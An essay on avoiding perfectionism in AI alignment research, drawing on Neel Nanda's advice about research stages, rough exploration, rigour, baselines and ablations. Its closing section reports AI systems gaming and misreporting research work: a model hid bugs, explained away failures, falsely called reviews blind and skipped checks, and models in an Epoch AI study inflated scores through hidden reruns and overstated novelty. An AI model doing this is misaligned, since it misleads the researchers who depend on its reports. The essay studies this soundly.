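# Fighting perfectionism in alignment research: good-enough experiments and write-ups

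## What the advice is and where it comes from

Perfectionism means continuing to improve something when further improvement is no longer worth the time it takes from other work. In an invented example from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, a researcher suspects that a language model's internal activations encode its user's age. She spends three days rewriting her script so that it will run on any model, and a fourth on the colours and labels of a figure. On the fifth day she tries the idea on thirty conversations and finds nothing. She could have learned that on the first afternoon with her ugly original script.

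Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has written a lot of advice against perfectionism. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of AI models through their weights and activations. He tells junior researchers to work quickly and roughly while they explore a problem, and to be rigorous once they have a claim to defend. People who like the first half of this advice tend to forget the second, so it helps to specify which work can be rough.

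### Polish and rigour

Polish is work that improves the look, generality or finish of code, plots or prose without changing how likely the claim is to be true or understood. Rigour is work that makes a false claim more likely to be caught, such as comparing a new method with a baseline (the simple or standard method it has to beat), running controls and checking for bugs. The researcher above spent four days on polish. If she had spent an hour of that time on rigour, by checking that her script read the right layer of the model, her null result would have been stronger evidence.

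Nanda (2025) does not define the two words in *How I Think About My Research Process*, but his standard for a write-up depends on the difference between them. He says that a write-up need not be polished, but that its evidence must be strong enough to inform someone's opinion.

The same kind of task can be polish in one case and substantive in another. Renaming variables is usually polish, but it matters if it reveals that two of them hold the same data. Enlarging axis labels is also polish, but fixing an axis that starts at 90 per cent and makes a two-point gap look enormous corrects a defect in the evidence. Rewriting a paragraph that nobody could follow is more than polish because it affects whether readers understand the claim. A workable test, inferred from the definitions, is whether skipping the task would make a false claim more likely to be accepted or a true one more likely to confuse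 readers. If it would do neither, the task can wait.

### Nanda's four stages

Nanda came to the field from pure mathematics at Cambridge. He writes in *About Me* that he worked on language models at Anthropic under the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, and then worked independently before running the DeepMind team. He does most of his mentoring through MATS, a programme with summer and winter rounds in which junior researchers work full time on AI safety under an established researcher. According to his MATS mentor page, *Neel Nanda*, he has worked with about 60 of them.

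The research-process post, from April 2025, draws on that experience and on the more than 20 papers he had supervised by then. He presents its advice as a way of working that has suited him and others, and expects it to carry over to empirical sciences with short feedback loops. This is a mentor's judgement, made without a comparison group, in a field where an experiment may take minutes. Where one experiment takes a year, a quick first attempt may not be possible.

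The post divides a project into four stages, each with its own goal. In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem, and a beginner can take one from a mentor or extend an existing paper. In exploration, she has no firm hypothesis and tries to learn as much as possible about the problem. Nanda gives the example of starting with the question of what changes in a language model when developers fine-tune it for chat. The researcher runs many experiments and plots the data in different ways, without waiting to find the best possible experiment. She measures progress by how much she learns per hour.

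The understanding stage begins once the researcher has a hypothesis specific enough to write down and some idea of what evidence would bear on it. In Nanda's example, the hypothesis is that chat models store a summary of the user's prompt at the marker that closes the user's turn. The researcher then gathers evidence for and against the hypothesis until she is convinced it is true or false. In the distillation stage, she reduces the findings to a few claims, supports them well enough to convince a sceptic, and writes them up. Nanda calls this a higher bar than convincing oneself. An outsider may be more sceptical to begin with, and has not seen the months of small results that persuaded the researcher.

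Projects can also return to earlier stages. A researcher who finds during distillation that a result is messy may go back to testing, or even to exploring, and Nanda regards this as normal.

His diagnosis of why beginners stall ties the scheme to perfectionism. They are still exploring, he thinks, but believe that they have reached understanding, so they expect a clear hypothesis and an obvious next step and feel bad for having neither. They are holding an early stage to the standard of a later one. (The reverse mistake, carrying the looseness of exploration into a published claim, is where the danger of false results comes in.)

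A sentence early in the post sums up the advice for many readers: "Your standards are likely too high." It closes a cautionary note about frustration, dead ends, failed hypotheses and imposter syndrome, in which Nanda also tells readers to take breaks. Years before, he had used nearly the same words as the title of a blog post, *Your Standards are Too High*. There he calls himself a perfectionist who remembers the marks he lost in an exam however well he did, and who kicks himself because a good idea looks obvious in hindsight. The standards in question are the ones people use to judge themselves. It would be a stretch to read the sentence as permission to drop a baseline, especially since the second post of the sequence, *My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025), puts truth-seeking first among the mindsets a researcher needs, ahead of prioritisation and moving fast.

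### A month of rough drafts

The nearest thing to data in Nanda's case against perfectionism comes from blogging. In 2020 he set himself to publish a post every day for a month. The idea came out of sessions with a productivity coach, who had noticed that he resisted committing to any solution that seemed imperfect. One of his goals was to become less of a perfectionist, so he decided to publish only rough first drafts, and treated the blog as a separate arena with lower standards. Nanda, in *On blog posts*, reported the results a week after the month ended. (That retrospective is post 27 on his blog. Post 33 appears under 29 September 2020 in the archive of GreaterWrong (2020), a mirror of the forum LessWrong, so the experiment was over by then.)

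He had one earlier post to compare with, on how to notice emotions, which he had drafted, redrafted and edited using feedback from about ten people. It took about 20 hours for 5,000 words, or roughly 4 words a minute. The daily posts averaged about 28 words a minute, seven times as fast. They totaled some 67,000 words, which would take about 40 hours to write at that average speed and nearly 270 hours at the speed of the emotions post.

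The feedback on the rough posts was, if anything, more positive. Nanda thought the posts had flaws that he could have fixed with more time, but that he was badly calibrated about which flaws mattered and had been "fixing" things that readers never minded. He decided that readers' reactions were a better guide than his own unease.

He explains the habit by loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size. Writers can see a flaw in a draft, and leaving it there feels awful. They also lose whatever else they could have done with the hours spent removing it, but they hardly notice that loss because they can't see it. He suggests making it concrete. By the end of the month, he knew he could write a good post from scratch in two or three hours. Spending two hours still felt like a small loss to him, but giving up a post he could have written in that time felt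 like a big one.

The retrospective's second argument is that a writer gains more by making many attempts than by trying to make sure each one succeeds, because people forget a mediocre post but share a very good one widely. Nanda's later post *Seek Upside Risk* gives this argument a mathematical form borrowed from reinforcement learning. Someone choosing between uncertain options can estimate a 95 per cent confidence range for the payoff of each and pick the one with the highest upper confidence bound. This favours options they know little about, since those have wide ranges. The method suits exploratory experiments well but published findings much less, because a false finding that other people build on does not disappear as a dull blog post does.

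The month is limited evidence because it had one subject and no control. The comparison is between about 26 posts and a single earlier one on a different topic. Many of the daily posts repeated advice he had often given in conversation, so he may have done part of the drafting aloud, years before. He was also getting practice as he went. The feedback came from readers who chose to write to him, and he promoted the posts he liked best, which biases the sample towards the good ones. The drafts were not uniformly rough either. He spent at least twice as long on introductions, since a reader who misses the point there may miss it altogether, and called this "perfectionism done right". By the definitions above, it is hardly perfectionism, because it changes what readers understand.

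Nanda's daily writing time also grew, from a planned 15 minutes to about three hours by the end. He considered that well worth it, but writing faster did not free up hours for anything else, at least not during that month. The experiment supports the narrower but still useful conclusion that one self-described perfectionist had badly misjudged how much editing a post needed, and could find this out only by publishing without the editing. He said that he was still a perfectionist afterwards and found the lesson hard to transfer outside blogging. His blog still carries a notice that its posts are rough drafts with minimal editing, and that readers should not take them as the best statement of his views.

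### "Done is better than perfect"

Others had made the general case before the 2025 post, for different kinds of work. The best-known slogan for it is Facebook's "Done is better than perfect." The company's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012), filed for its first public sale of shares, includes a letter to investors from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He describes a "Hacker Way" of building things through quick releases and small iterations instead of trying to get everything right at once, and says the company had painted the slogan on its walls as a reminder to keep shipping. A few months later, Fortune (2012) found it on posters all over the campus, beside another with the slogan about moving fast and breaking things.

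Zuckerberg's letter mentions a testing framework that could try out thousands of versions of the site at once. This matters because it lets an engineer release something half-right, compare it with the alternatives and replace it. A researcher who publishes a half-right claim about a language model has no such framework, so she has to be rigorous, which means building the test herself.

Nate Soares discusses how much effort to put into a task in *Replacing Guilt*, a blog series that Nanda recommends to people who motivate themselves by guilt. His example is a student whose teachers encourage ever higher quality on a paper. Some students comply, while others rebel and do as little as they can. Soares thinks both groups have lost sight of why they are taking the class. The right target depends on that reason, and could be a pass, a top grade, or a real grasp of the material, which may take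 far more work than a top grade. He advises the student to hit the target with as little effort as possible, leaving some margin because people overestimate themselves. He does not favor speed in general, since some goals set the target so high that one can only do one's utmost. Nanda's stages fit this rule closely because each has its own goal and so its own standard, though this is an interpretation and Nanda does not present them that way.

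Cal Newport's *Perfectionism is a Loser's Strategy* is about how much to polish work. Newport, a computer scientist who writes about work habits, had just submitted a grant proposal and was fighting the urge to keep editing it. He thinks most of the value of such a product comes from the underlying ability, a smaller share from packaging good enough for the audience to take it seriously, and the least from polishing past that threshold, which also causes the most stress. He drew these proportions as a chart, but they are his intuition. His threshold was not low, since the proposal took him around 100 hours.

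A commenter asked Newport how he knew the threshold was 100 hours and not 50 or 110. Newport answered that people learn such thresholds by staying in a small number of fields, which doesn't much help a beginner, who lacks that experience. Another commenter pointed to biomedical funding, where reviewers often cannot tell the top third of applications apart and fund fewer than a tenth. A little more polish might then decide whether an application is funded. Newport's argument works best where reviewers can see differences in substance.

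Holden Karnofsky, in *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, goes further than any of them, because he is willing to cut rigour as well as polish. He draws on his years at the charity evaluator GiveWell, working on questions such as where to donate, where it is hard to tell if you are making progress and the goal keeps shifting. His "vices" are laziness, impatience, hubris and self-preservation. Laziness means, among other things, changing the thesis instead of resolving a hard sub-question, for instance from "these are the best charities" to "these are the best by the following imperfect criteria". He aims for the lowest level of rigour at which a piece would still be the best available answer, and measures rigour by how many hours a critic would need to show that the conclusion is badly off. GiveWell's first milestone was ten hours for a reasonably smart critic without much knowledge of the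 subject.

This is defensible because the researcher claims less when there is less evidence. Cutting the checks but keeping the original claim follows only half of Karnofsky's advice, and that half is bad advice on its own. He also intends his tips for people who are already careful to the point of punishing themselves. He thinks most people who investigate important questions publish a belief with a little evidence they have not examined properly, and he would write very different tips for them. The "likely" in Nanda's warning should be restricted in the same way, because a junior researcher who habitually skips baselines does not have standards that are too high.

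## Running rough experiments in exploration and sprints

A researcher who is still exploring has no firm hypothesis, so she can't judge an experiment by how well it would test one. Nanda recommends judging it by information gained per unit time. Projects usually begin in confusion, and each result changes what is worth asking next, so the experiments have to run one after another and progress depends on how long each one takes.

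The measure favours quick experiments for another reason. Nanda points out that early in a project it is hard to tell which experiment would be most useful but fairly easy to tell which ones are feasible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 20-minute test has a one in four chance of changing the researcher's mind, and a 16-hour test has a nine in ten chance. The short test yields 0.75 expected changes of mind per hour (0.25 divided by a third of an hour) and the long one about 0.06. Even if she had overestimated the short test's chances tenfold, it would still yield more per hour. This calculation assumes that she learns something new from each quick test, which she would not from ten small variations on one plot. Nanda wants the information to be diverse, because that is how a researcher notices that she has started to believe something false.

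*How I Think About My Research Process* describes beginners who stall because they expect to have a hypothesis already. They will probably also look for the "best" experiment, though this is an inference. The best experiment is the one that best separates rival hypotheses, so someone who has none can search for it indefinitely. Nanda thinks people often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on. He thinks the usual picture of hypothesis testing is misleading at this stage because people can't yet list the possible explanations, and the most likely one is something they haven't thought of.

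### Getting to a result quickly

For any new direction, Nanda asks how he could find out as fast as possible that it is doomed. He looks for an assumption the project depends on and thinks of the crudest experiment that could show it to be wrong. Several crude tests from different angles are often better than one careful test. The researcher in the invented example, who thinks a model encodes its user's age, could start by reading ten conversations and guessing the users' ages herself. If she can't, the conversations may contain little evidence of age for the model to use. Before any experiment that will take more than 30 minutes, Nanda would have her stop and brainstorm faster ways to learn the same thing.

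Nanda recommends writing and debugging code on the smallest model that will do, then moving to the model of interest. Where an experiment involves training, a small amount of data is enough to look for "signs of life". If a long training run is unavoidable, a researcher can add early measurements that will reveal a failure before the run ends. A small model may give a null result because it lacks the ability being studied, so it is safer to use it to find bugs than to settle the research question (an inference from what Nanda uses small models for).

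Nanda works in a notebook, a document in which a researcher can run pieces of code one at a time and see the output beneath each. He keeps results in a data frame, essentially a table in memory, rather than in a fixed plotting service such as Weights and Biases. With a table, a researcher can try any plot she thinks of. When experiments are short, Nanda suggests aiming for a new plot every few minutes.

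It is easy to forget earlier findings at that pace. Nanda advises keeping a research log, which can be as informal as a Slack channel, and a separate "highlights" document for the most interesting results, where connections are easier to spot. A researcher who runs out of ideas can read the model's outputs, change the prompt, look through the dataset, or set a five-minute timer and list things she is curious about. Nanda calls this gaining surface area, and it doesn't require a plan.

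### A weekend on Othello-GPT

In 2023, Nanda tried working this way on Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network was given lists of previous moves but never shown a board. Li and colleagues used probes, small classifiers that read a property off a network's activations, to recover the state of each square. Non-linear probes had an error rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with 20.4 per cent for linear probes, which can only read off fixed directions in the activations. The network seemed to store the board in a non-linear form, which would have been a problem for the many interpretability methods that look for directions.

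Nanda got the main results of *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* in about 20 hours over two and a half days, and thought the most important change in how he worked was suppressing his perfectionism. He wanted to compare two games that differed in one detail, but could not find a principled way to change a move without changing everything after it, so he changed only the last move. He then copied the model's activations from one game into the other, one component at a time, to see which components affected the prediction, and found that a single neuron mattered a great deal.

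He first thought of running the network on thousands or even millions of games to find out what the neuron responded to. Instead, he ran a batch of 100 and looked at the 1 per cent of moves where it responded most strongly. On odd-numbered moves the neuron responded to white on one square and black on another, and on even-numbered moves to the reverse. The network plays both sides, so he guessed that it tracks "my colour" and "their colour". That would explain why linear probes had failed, since a direction that means black on one move means white on the next. He was inclined to check more neurons first, but he was late for work, so he trained a linear probe on one side's moves straight away. It was almost perfectly accurate. When he used the direction the probe had found to reverse a square's colour, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

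Nanda also listed what went wrong. He spent about four hours, a fifth of the total, on making beautiful plots and debugging their animations, and thought he could have spent much less. He loaded 4.5 million games when 10,000 would have been more than enough. He trained the probe on layer 6, although the network had already computed the board state by layer 4. He also left out the first and last five moves of each game, which made his task somewhat easier than Li's. He considered the interventions the weakest part because he had only a few case studies and no systematic benchmark, and had to fiddle with a scaling factor.

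He nearly published a mistake. A draft figure seemed to show neurons devoted to detecting empty squares, which excited him until he asked why such an easy task would need them. Legal moves have to land on empty squares, so his probe for emptiness had partly picked up the directions the network uses to output its moves. The write-up took far longer than the research, and he still warned that it probably contained errors in the finer details.

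The central claim held up. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) gave further evidence that the network represents "my colour" against "opponent's colour", and used simple vector arithmetic to control its behaviour. Martin Wattenberg co-wrote the original Othello paper and had expected the representation to be truly non-linear, so his co-authorship of the follow-up adds some support, even though Nanda led both the follow-up and the earlier work behind the claim.

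This is only one project, and Nanda thought he had been lucky. He said he had no idea whether beginners should copy his speed, since he knew from experience which details he could ignore. There is also a selection effect, because he would have had much less reason to write three posts about the weekend if it had produced nothing.

### What can stay rough

The table combines Nanda's advice with inferences from it. The first four items can stay rough during exploration, and the last three need care from the first day.

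| Item | During exploration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable code | Write something that works, and make a function once the same lines keep coming back | Nanda |
| Figure styling | Stop when the researcher herself can read the plot | Inferred from the four hours he spent on Othello plots |
| Sample size | Use enough data to see signs of life | Nanda |
| Single case studies | Study one prompt in depth if it is interesting | Nanda |
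| Reading the data | Look at actual examples before trusting a summary of them | Nanda recommends it strongly; treating it as compulsory is inferred |
| Token format | Check it against the model's documentation | Nanda |
| Record of runs | Note the model, data and settings behind each result | Nanda asks for a log of findings; the contents are inferred |

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A chat model's input also needs special markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and these differ between models. A researcher who uses the wrong markers may get no error message and only slightly worse performance, which Nanda warns is hard to notice and can corrupt the results. He suggests running the model on a published evaluation and comparing the scores.

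Reading the data catches a similar silent failure. Nanda says that datasets are often quite bad, and that noticing their flaws and building a better one can be most of the work of a project. If half the conversations in the age example contained the user's date of birth, a probe could score well by picking up the date, and plotting accuracy by layer wouldn't reveal the problem.

It is harder to decide which code can be rough. Nanda accepts that haste can introduce bugs that waste more time than it saved. He offers no formula, but suggests experimenting with the balance and looking first for ways to go faster that don't have this drawback, above all choosing better experiments. One workable rule, inferred rather than taken from Nanda, is to be most careful where a bug would produce a believable number. A plotting function that crashes wastes two minutes, but code that silently reads layer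 5 instead of layer 6 can waste a week. Code written by an AI system also needs more thorough checking once a claim depends on it.

### Time limits and sprints

Nanda gives beginners and more experienced researchers different limits on how long to continue without learning anything. Someone practising on small throwaway projects should change approach after two hours, and can pick another problem after two or three dead ends. Someone on a more ambitious project should change approach after five hours and seriously consider a new project after two days. He doesn't explain the difference, but larger projects probably need more setting up before they yield anything, and a beginner has less to lose by abandoning a problem she chose a day ago.

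These limits concern learning, not success. An experiment that rules out an explanation should reset the clock, but three hours spent tidying a working script should not. The researcher also has to notice that the time has passed. Nanda suggests setting a timer every hour or two as a prompt to ask whether she is making progress. He also suggests reviewing priorities at least once a day, and at greater length once a week. Between reviews, she should carry out the plan without worrying whether it is the best one, because he regards choosing a plan and carrying it out as separate modes of work.

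For people learning the craft, he sets limits by keeping projects short. They start with two to four weeks of mini-projects, each lasting one to five days. The purpose is to practise exploring and testing, so he tells them not to worry about finding the best idea or writing the work up. He suggests extending a published paper and avoiding anything that needs a lot of computing power. After each project, they spend at least an hour reviewing what they tried, what worked, which mistakes they made and what they would do differently.

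The next stage is sprints of one to two weeks, each ending with a review of an hour or two and a deliberate decision to continue or change project. Nanda's default is to change, unless the project seems truly promising. A researcher two weeks into a project can nearly always think of one more experiment, so if continuing were the default, she could stay for months. Nanda's rule means she will sometimes drop a good project that was slow to start, but that seems acceptable while practice is the main thing she gets from any project. It would be a poor rule for someone who had spent a year building a dataset.

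### Switching too often

The same rules can harm someone who already gives up easily. Nanda warns that people who keep switching without exploring anything properly will learn nothing. Every change of project requires new background reading, data and code, and a person who leaves at the first difficulty never learns how to get past one. Nanda found a narrow focus useful in the Othello project, where he kept asking why one neuron mattered so much, even though he felt the question was too small to lead anywhere general.

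For this reason, Nanda says that different people need different advice. Some get stuck in rabbit holes and have to learn to move on. Others are too indecisive to start, because they are waiting for a perfect opportunity that doesn't exist. He thinks readers probably know which type they are, and tells them to ignore the advice meant for the other. But they may be wrong about their type, given how badly he had misjudged his own blog posts. A researcher can use her research log to check (again an inference). If it shows six directions in a week and no answer to any question, she should stay with each direction for longer. If it shows four days on one odd data point, she should apply the two-hour limit. If it is empty because she has spent the week comparing possible projects, she should pick one and run something this afternoon.

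### Twelve hours on a MATS application

Applicants to Nanda's MATS stream have to do all of this under a deadline. In the round that closed on 29 August 2025, he asked them to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, making progress on an interpretability problem of their choice. They could spend up to two more hours on the executive summary, and general learning beforehand didn't count toward the limit. He wanted a hypothesis, evidence for and against it, and a clear account of both that ideally taught him something. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant's account of an earlier round, quotes his comment that admission to his stream depends heavily on a work task and involves no interviews.

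About 32 applicants went on to a five-week online exploration phase, which ended in a two-week sprint in pairs. Nanda then chose about eight people for the 12-week research phase, based largely on their sprints. In *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, Ha (2025) announced the same structure and numbers for the following round, with applications due on 23 December 2025, but did not specify the number of hours for the task.

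The newest general round, for a programme starting in January 2027, closed on 6 September 2026. MATS says its empirical track has central assessments, including a three-to-five-hour coding test for those who reach it, followed by interviews and work tests that vary by stream. It doesn't say whether Nanda still sets the 12-hour task. The rules on AI tools also need checking, because Nanda strongly recommended language models for his 2025 task, but in its *Frequently asked questions* MATS now forbids applicants to use them to write any part of an application unless a particular test or form allows it.

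The division of hours below is an illustration, not Nanda's own schedule. It uses the question of whether a model encodes its user's age.

| Hours | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Read 30 conversations, talk to the model, check the token format |
| 2–4 | Run quick probes on a little data, plot accuracy by layer, look at the errors |
| 5 | Review the log, then write down one hypothesis or change approach |
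| 6–8 | Test the hypothesis on new conversations, against a baseline that guesses age from the words alone |
| 9–10 | Try to explain the result away |
| 11–12 | Write up the findings from the log |
| Up to 2 extra | Write the executive summary |

Applicants are most likely to skip the fifth hour. If an applicant's first probes have found nothing, she still has time to try another approach, and the 20-hour maximum leaves room to change approach once more. If they have found something, she has to stop exploring while it is still going well, because the remaining hours are barely enough to check whether the result is true.

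## When to raise the standard of evidence

By the sixth hour of that schedule, the applicant may have a result that looks good but came from hurried code and a small sample, after several failed attempts. Results like this are often false, which is the obvious objection to Nanda's advice.

Hurried code has more bugs, including silent ones that produce believable numbers. Someone who runs thirty quick experiments a week will also sometimes see a striking pattern that is only noise. She will follow it up, and may spend the rest of the week building on a false result. Bugs can also make a true idea seem to fail, and once she drops it, probably nobody will go back to check. After three months of working without controls, she may find it hard to start using them when she writes the paper.

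Nanda's view gives the critics some support. He estimates that at least half of papers are "basically useless due to insufficient skepticism", and he often dismisses a paper because nobody tested a simple, boring explanation of its results. His estimate is an impression rather than a count, and he doesn't blame speed. People usually spend months on a paper, so working slowly evidently doesn't prevent the problem. But if he is even roughly right, a junior researcher can't rely on her field's norms to catch her mistakes.

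### How the standard rises

Nanda argues that a false belief does little harm early in a project but a lot later. During exploration, he thinks a researcher can believe something false for a while, provided she keeps trying to disprove it and keeps getting varied information. He worries more that she will get attached to one or two ideas and rush to test the first plausible one. He thinks she should first look for anomalies it doesn't explain and ask other people for rival explanations. He also considers too much scepticism a mistake at this stage. She has to develop an unproven idea somewhat to learn what it predicts, and she needs those predictions to design a good test.

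Once a researcher has a hypothesis, she should test it with quantitative evidence. If she must use case studies, she should pick them at random, or study several if there are few to choose from, because people cherry-pick without noticing. One solid example is enough, however, to show that something happens at least once. She should also check whether each piece of evidence is more likely under her hypothesis than under a rival one.

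Suppose a researcher's probe guesses users' ages well. She thinks the model represents age, but the probe might only be detecting topics such as homework and pensions. If high accuracy had a 90 per cent chance under her hypothesis and an 80 per cent chance under the rival (all numbers here are invented), seeing it would multiply the odds in her favour by only 1.125. A grandmother asking for help with a child's homework is a much better test. If the probe had an 80 per cent chance of answering "old" under her hypothesis and a 20 per cent chance under the rival, that answer would multiply the odds by four.

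Before publication, a researcher has to convince a sceptic. *How I Think About My Research Process* says this means providing strong evidence, not writing so well that nobody notices the flaws. Nanda suggests imagining an obnoxious sceptic who keeps finding reasons not to believe her, and asking which experiments would leave that person with nothing to say. He thinks a shallow case can be enough for a side claim that is unimportant, or for a claim that was very plausible to begin with. I infer that it would be sensible to label such claims as lightly tested, because readers will otherwise assume they have the same support as the main result.

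She can also reduce the amount of evidence she needs by claiming less. According to MATS's *AI Interpretability*, Nanda much prefers applications that make a small, rigorous claim to ones that make a fascinating but overconfident one. "This probe predicts age on these 200 conversations better than the words alone do" needs far less evidence than "language models know how old you are".

The weak point in his reply is that it relies on the researcher to notice when the standard should change. Nanda warns that too little scepticism "just feels like doing research." Since he also thinks beginners misjudge which stage they are in, some will presumably carry exploratory standards into a paper without deciding to. An external trigger would help. One possibility, again inferred, is to raise the standard whenever someone else is about to rely on the result or the researcher is about to spend more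 than a week building on it.

### Ten ideas, two of them true

An invented example shows how much time rough tests can save and when they stop saving time. A researcher has ten ideas, two of which are true. A careful test takes 40 hours and is always right. A rough test takes 3 hours and passes 90 per cent of true ideas and 30 per cent of false ones.

If she tests all ten ideas carefully, she spends 400 hours and finds both true ones. If she starts with rough tests, she spends 30 hours on them, and on average 1.8 true ideas and 2.4 false ones pass. Testing those 4.2 ideas carefully takes another 168 hours, for a total of 198. This takes about half the time, but she sometimes loses a true idea.

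| Approach | Total hours | True ideas found | Hours per true idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful tests on all ten | 400 | 2 | 200 |
| Rough tests first, passing 30% of false ideas | 198 | 1.8 | 110 |
| Rough tests first, passing 90% of false ideas | 390 | 1.8 | 217 |

The saving depends on doing the careful tests afterwards. If she published everything that passed the rough test, 2.4 of her 4.2 findings, or 57 per cent, would be false. If only one of the ten ideas were true, 75 per cent of her findings would be false. Nanda tells researchers to distrust exciting results because most true results are dull and many false ones are exciting, so an exciting result needs more checking.

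The rough test can be ugly, small and imprecise, but the saving also depends on it rejecting enough false ideas. A test that passes 90 per cent of them saves only ten hours in total, and takes more hours per true idea than skipping the test. With these numbers, the test stops being worthwhile once it passes about 81 per cent of false ideas.

A researcher can check this by running the test on something she knows to be false. In the age example, she could shuffle the ages among the conversations, retrain the probe and score it on conversations it hasn't seen. If it still predicts the shuffled ages better than chance, the test is broken. Shuffling takes minutes, but it wouldn't reveal that a probe reads dates of birth from the text, because it also breaks the link between those dates and the ages.

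Even a careful test can be wrong. This is especially likely if the researcher builds it on the rough script she used for the first result, because any bug that produced that result will then help to confirm it.

### What each check catches

Baselines help researchers spot methods that work but that nobody needs. Nanda's example is the steering vector, a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A vector that makes a model more cheerful, say, still has to beat asking for cheerfulness in the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. The comparison also has to be fair. If a researcher tunes her own method for a week and runs the baseline on its default settings, any advantage may only reflect the extra tuning. Nanda suggests checking that the baseline does about as well as it did in earlier papers.

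Researchers can find the parts of a method that do nothing by running ablations, which remove one part at a time to see whether the rest still works. Nanda recommends doing this for every part of a complicated method. Otherwise, researchers tend to credit the method's success to whichever part they find most interesting.

Random examples let readers check for cherry-picking. Nanda wants every write-up to include some, from both the data and the results, even if they have to go in an appendix. A reader who can look through ten random conversations can judge whether the three in the main text are typical.

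Recording a claim before testing it catches explanations made up to fit the results. A pattern that a researcher noticed after looking at 20 plots will fit those plots. Nanda asks for an informal version of pre-registration, in which researchers track which results came before the claim and which came after. A dated line in the research log, followed by a test on new conversations, would be enough.

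Statistics help distinguish a real result from noise. Suppose the probe classifies each user as over or under 40, and gets 20 out of 30 right. Random guessing would do at least that well only about 5 per cent of the time, so the result looks respectable. But if she trained a probe on each of 24 layers and reported the best, the chance that at least one would do that well by luck would be about 70 per cent if the layers were independent. They aren't, so the true figure is lower, but still far above 5 per cent. To avoid this problem, she could choose the layer on one set of conversations and report its accuracy on another.

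Sharing code, data and models lets other people catch mistakes that the researcher can't see. Nanda suggests that, if there is time, researchers make sure the code runs on a fresh machine and include a helpful readme. Tidying code is often polish, but here it makes false claims easier to find.

### The vector that didn't matter

Nanda's example of a missing ablation comes from unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) designed a method called CUT to remove knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They told a model in one prompt that it was a novice at a topic such as penetration testing, and in another that it was an expert. They subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones to get a direction meant to represent the absence of knowledge. Then they trained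 the model to shift its activations in that direction on hazardous text and leave them unchanged on ordinary text. They described this as more precise than pushing towards a generic direction.

CUT reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, where guessing would give 25. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. Of three rival methods, the one that did best on the biosecurity questions left accuracy at 45.2 per cent and did more damage to general knowledge. However, beating these baselines doesn't show that CUT works for the reason its inventors give.

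One can test the reason by replacing the novice-minus-expert direction with a random one. The team soon did something similar. In a note dated 23 April 2024 in its code repository, copied by ecosyste.ms, it announced that it had simplified CUT into RMU, a method with similar performance. RMU training pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random vector. The abstract of the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) presents RMU in place of CUT. The ablation was imperfect, because CUT added its vector to the original activations and RMU replaces them. Still, if RMU does as well without the novice-minus-expert direction, that direction can't have contributed much to CUT.

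Nanda credits follow-up work with finding that a random vector did just as well and that the method simply broke the model, though the original team seems to deserve credit for the first finding. Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai gave evidence for the second in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal note on a few days of exploration during the summer 2024 round of MATS. They found that the RMU model flooded its own activations with a large random vector on hazardous prompts and then produced gibberish. When they blocked that vector, the model became coherent again and regained about 71 per cent of its lost score on biosecurity and 45 per cent on cybersecurity, which showed that much of the knowledge was still there. They thanked Li and colleagues for releasing the code and models, which made it easy for outsiders to study the method.

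RMU was still useful even though the reason given for why it worked was wrong. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still counts it among the most widely used unlearning methods. The vector's direction can also affect other behavior. When *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random vector with one associated with truth, the models still unlearned and also did better on a test of truthfulness. An ablation only shows whether a part matters for the things the researcher measures.

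### When an AI system runs the experiments

AI coding tools make rough experiments much quicker to produce, so checking them is now a larger share of the work. In September 2025, Nanda told researchers to make these tools a core part of how they write code. But if they had "vibe-coded" a key experiment, meaning that an AI system wrote the code and nobody read it closely, he advised them to re-implement it by hand before writing up. Re-implementing it also avoids building the careful test on the rough script.

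A fellow who attended MATS from January to March 2026 found that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote working code very quickly but hid bugs and explained away bad results. For instance, when an evaluation succeeded on two cases out of four, Claude might attribute the other two to noise. The fellow also asked it to arrange blind reviews, in which other AI agents would compare two datasets and identify the behaviour shown in one of them. Claude frequently named the behaviour in the file name, then reported that the review had been blind. When asked to go through a long list of responses, it often checked fewer than a tenth of them.

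The fellow also struggled to supervise four serious experiments at once. All four had critical logical flaws because no one could keep them all in mind. This is one person's experience with older models, but people's attention is still just as limited.

Owen and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, provide better evidence in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They asked two models to invent a training technique and compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better number. Transcripts show that both recognised the reruns would have this effect, and that Fable 5 had no other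 purpose for its own. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up altogether, while Fable 5 gave them only a brief mention.

This is the same error as reporting the best of 24 layers, except that a reader of Sol's write-up could not have known about it. A fair baseline would have had the same number of reruns. The write-ups also overstated the novelty of the methods, as did a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It scored highest with a technique derived from the human method, which it had probably seen in training, and never mentioned the source. The study covers only one research task, but even a careful reader of a finished paper can easily miss errors like these.

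Automated checking has improved a lot too. Nanda suggested in 2025 that researchers ask a language model to attack their arguments, but thought it probably wouldn't work. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how many errors such checkers find in policy evaluation papers. On the part of the benchmark with single errors, the best models found about 30 per cent at the start of an 18-month period and 99 per cent by July 2026. Policy evaluation is a different field from alignment, and these figures don't measure false alarms, but the improvement makes an automated check worth running on every draft.

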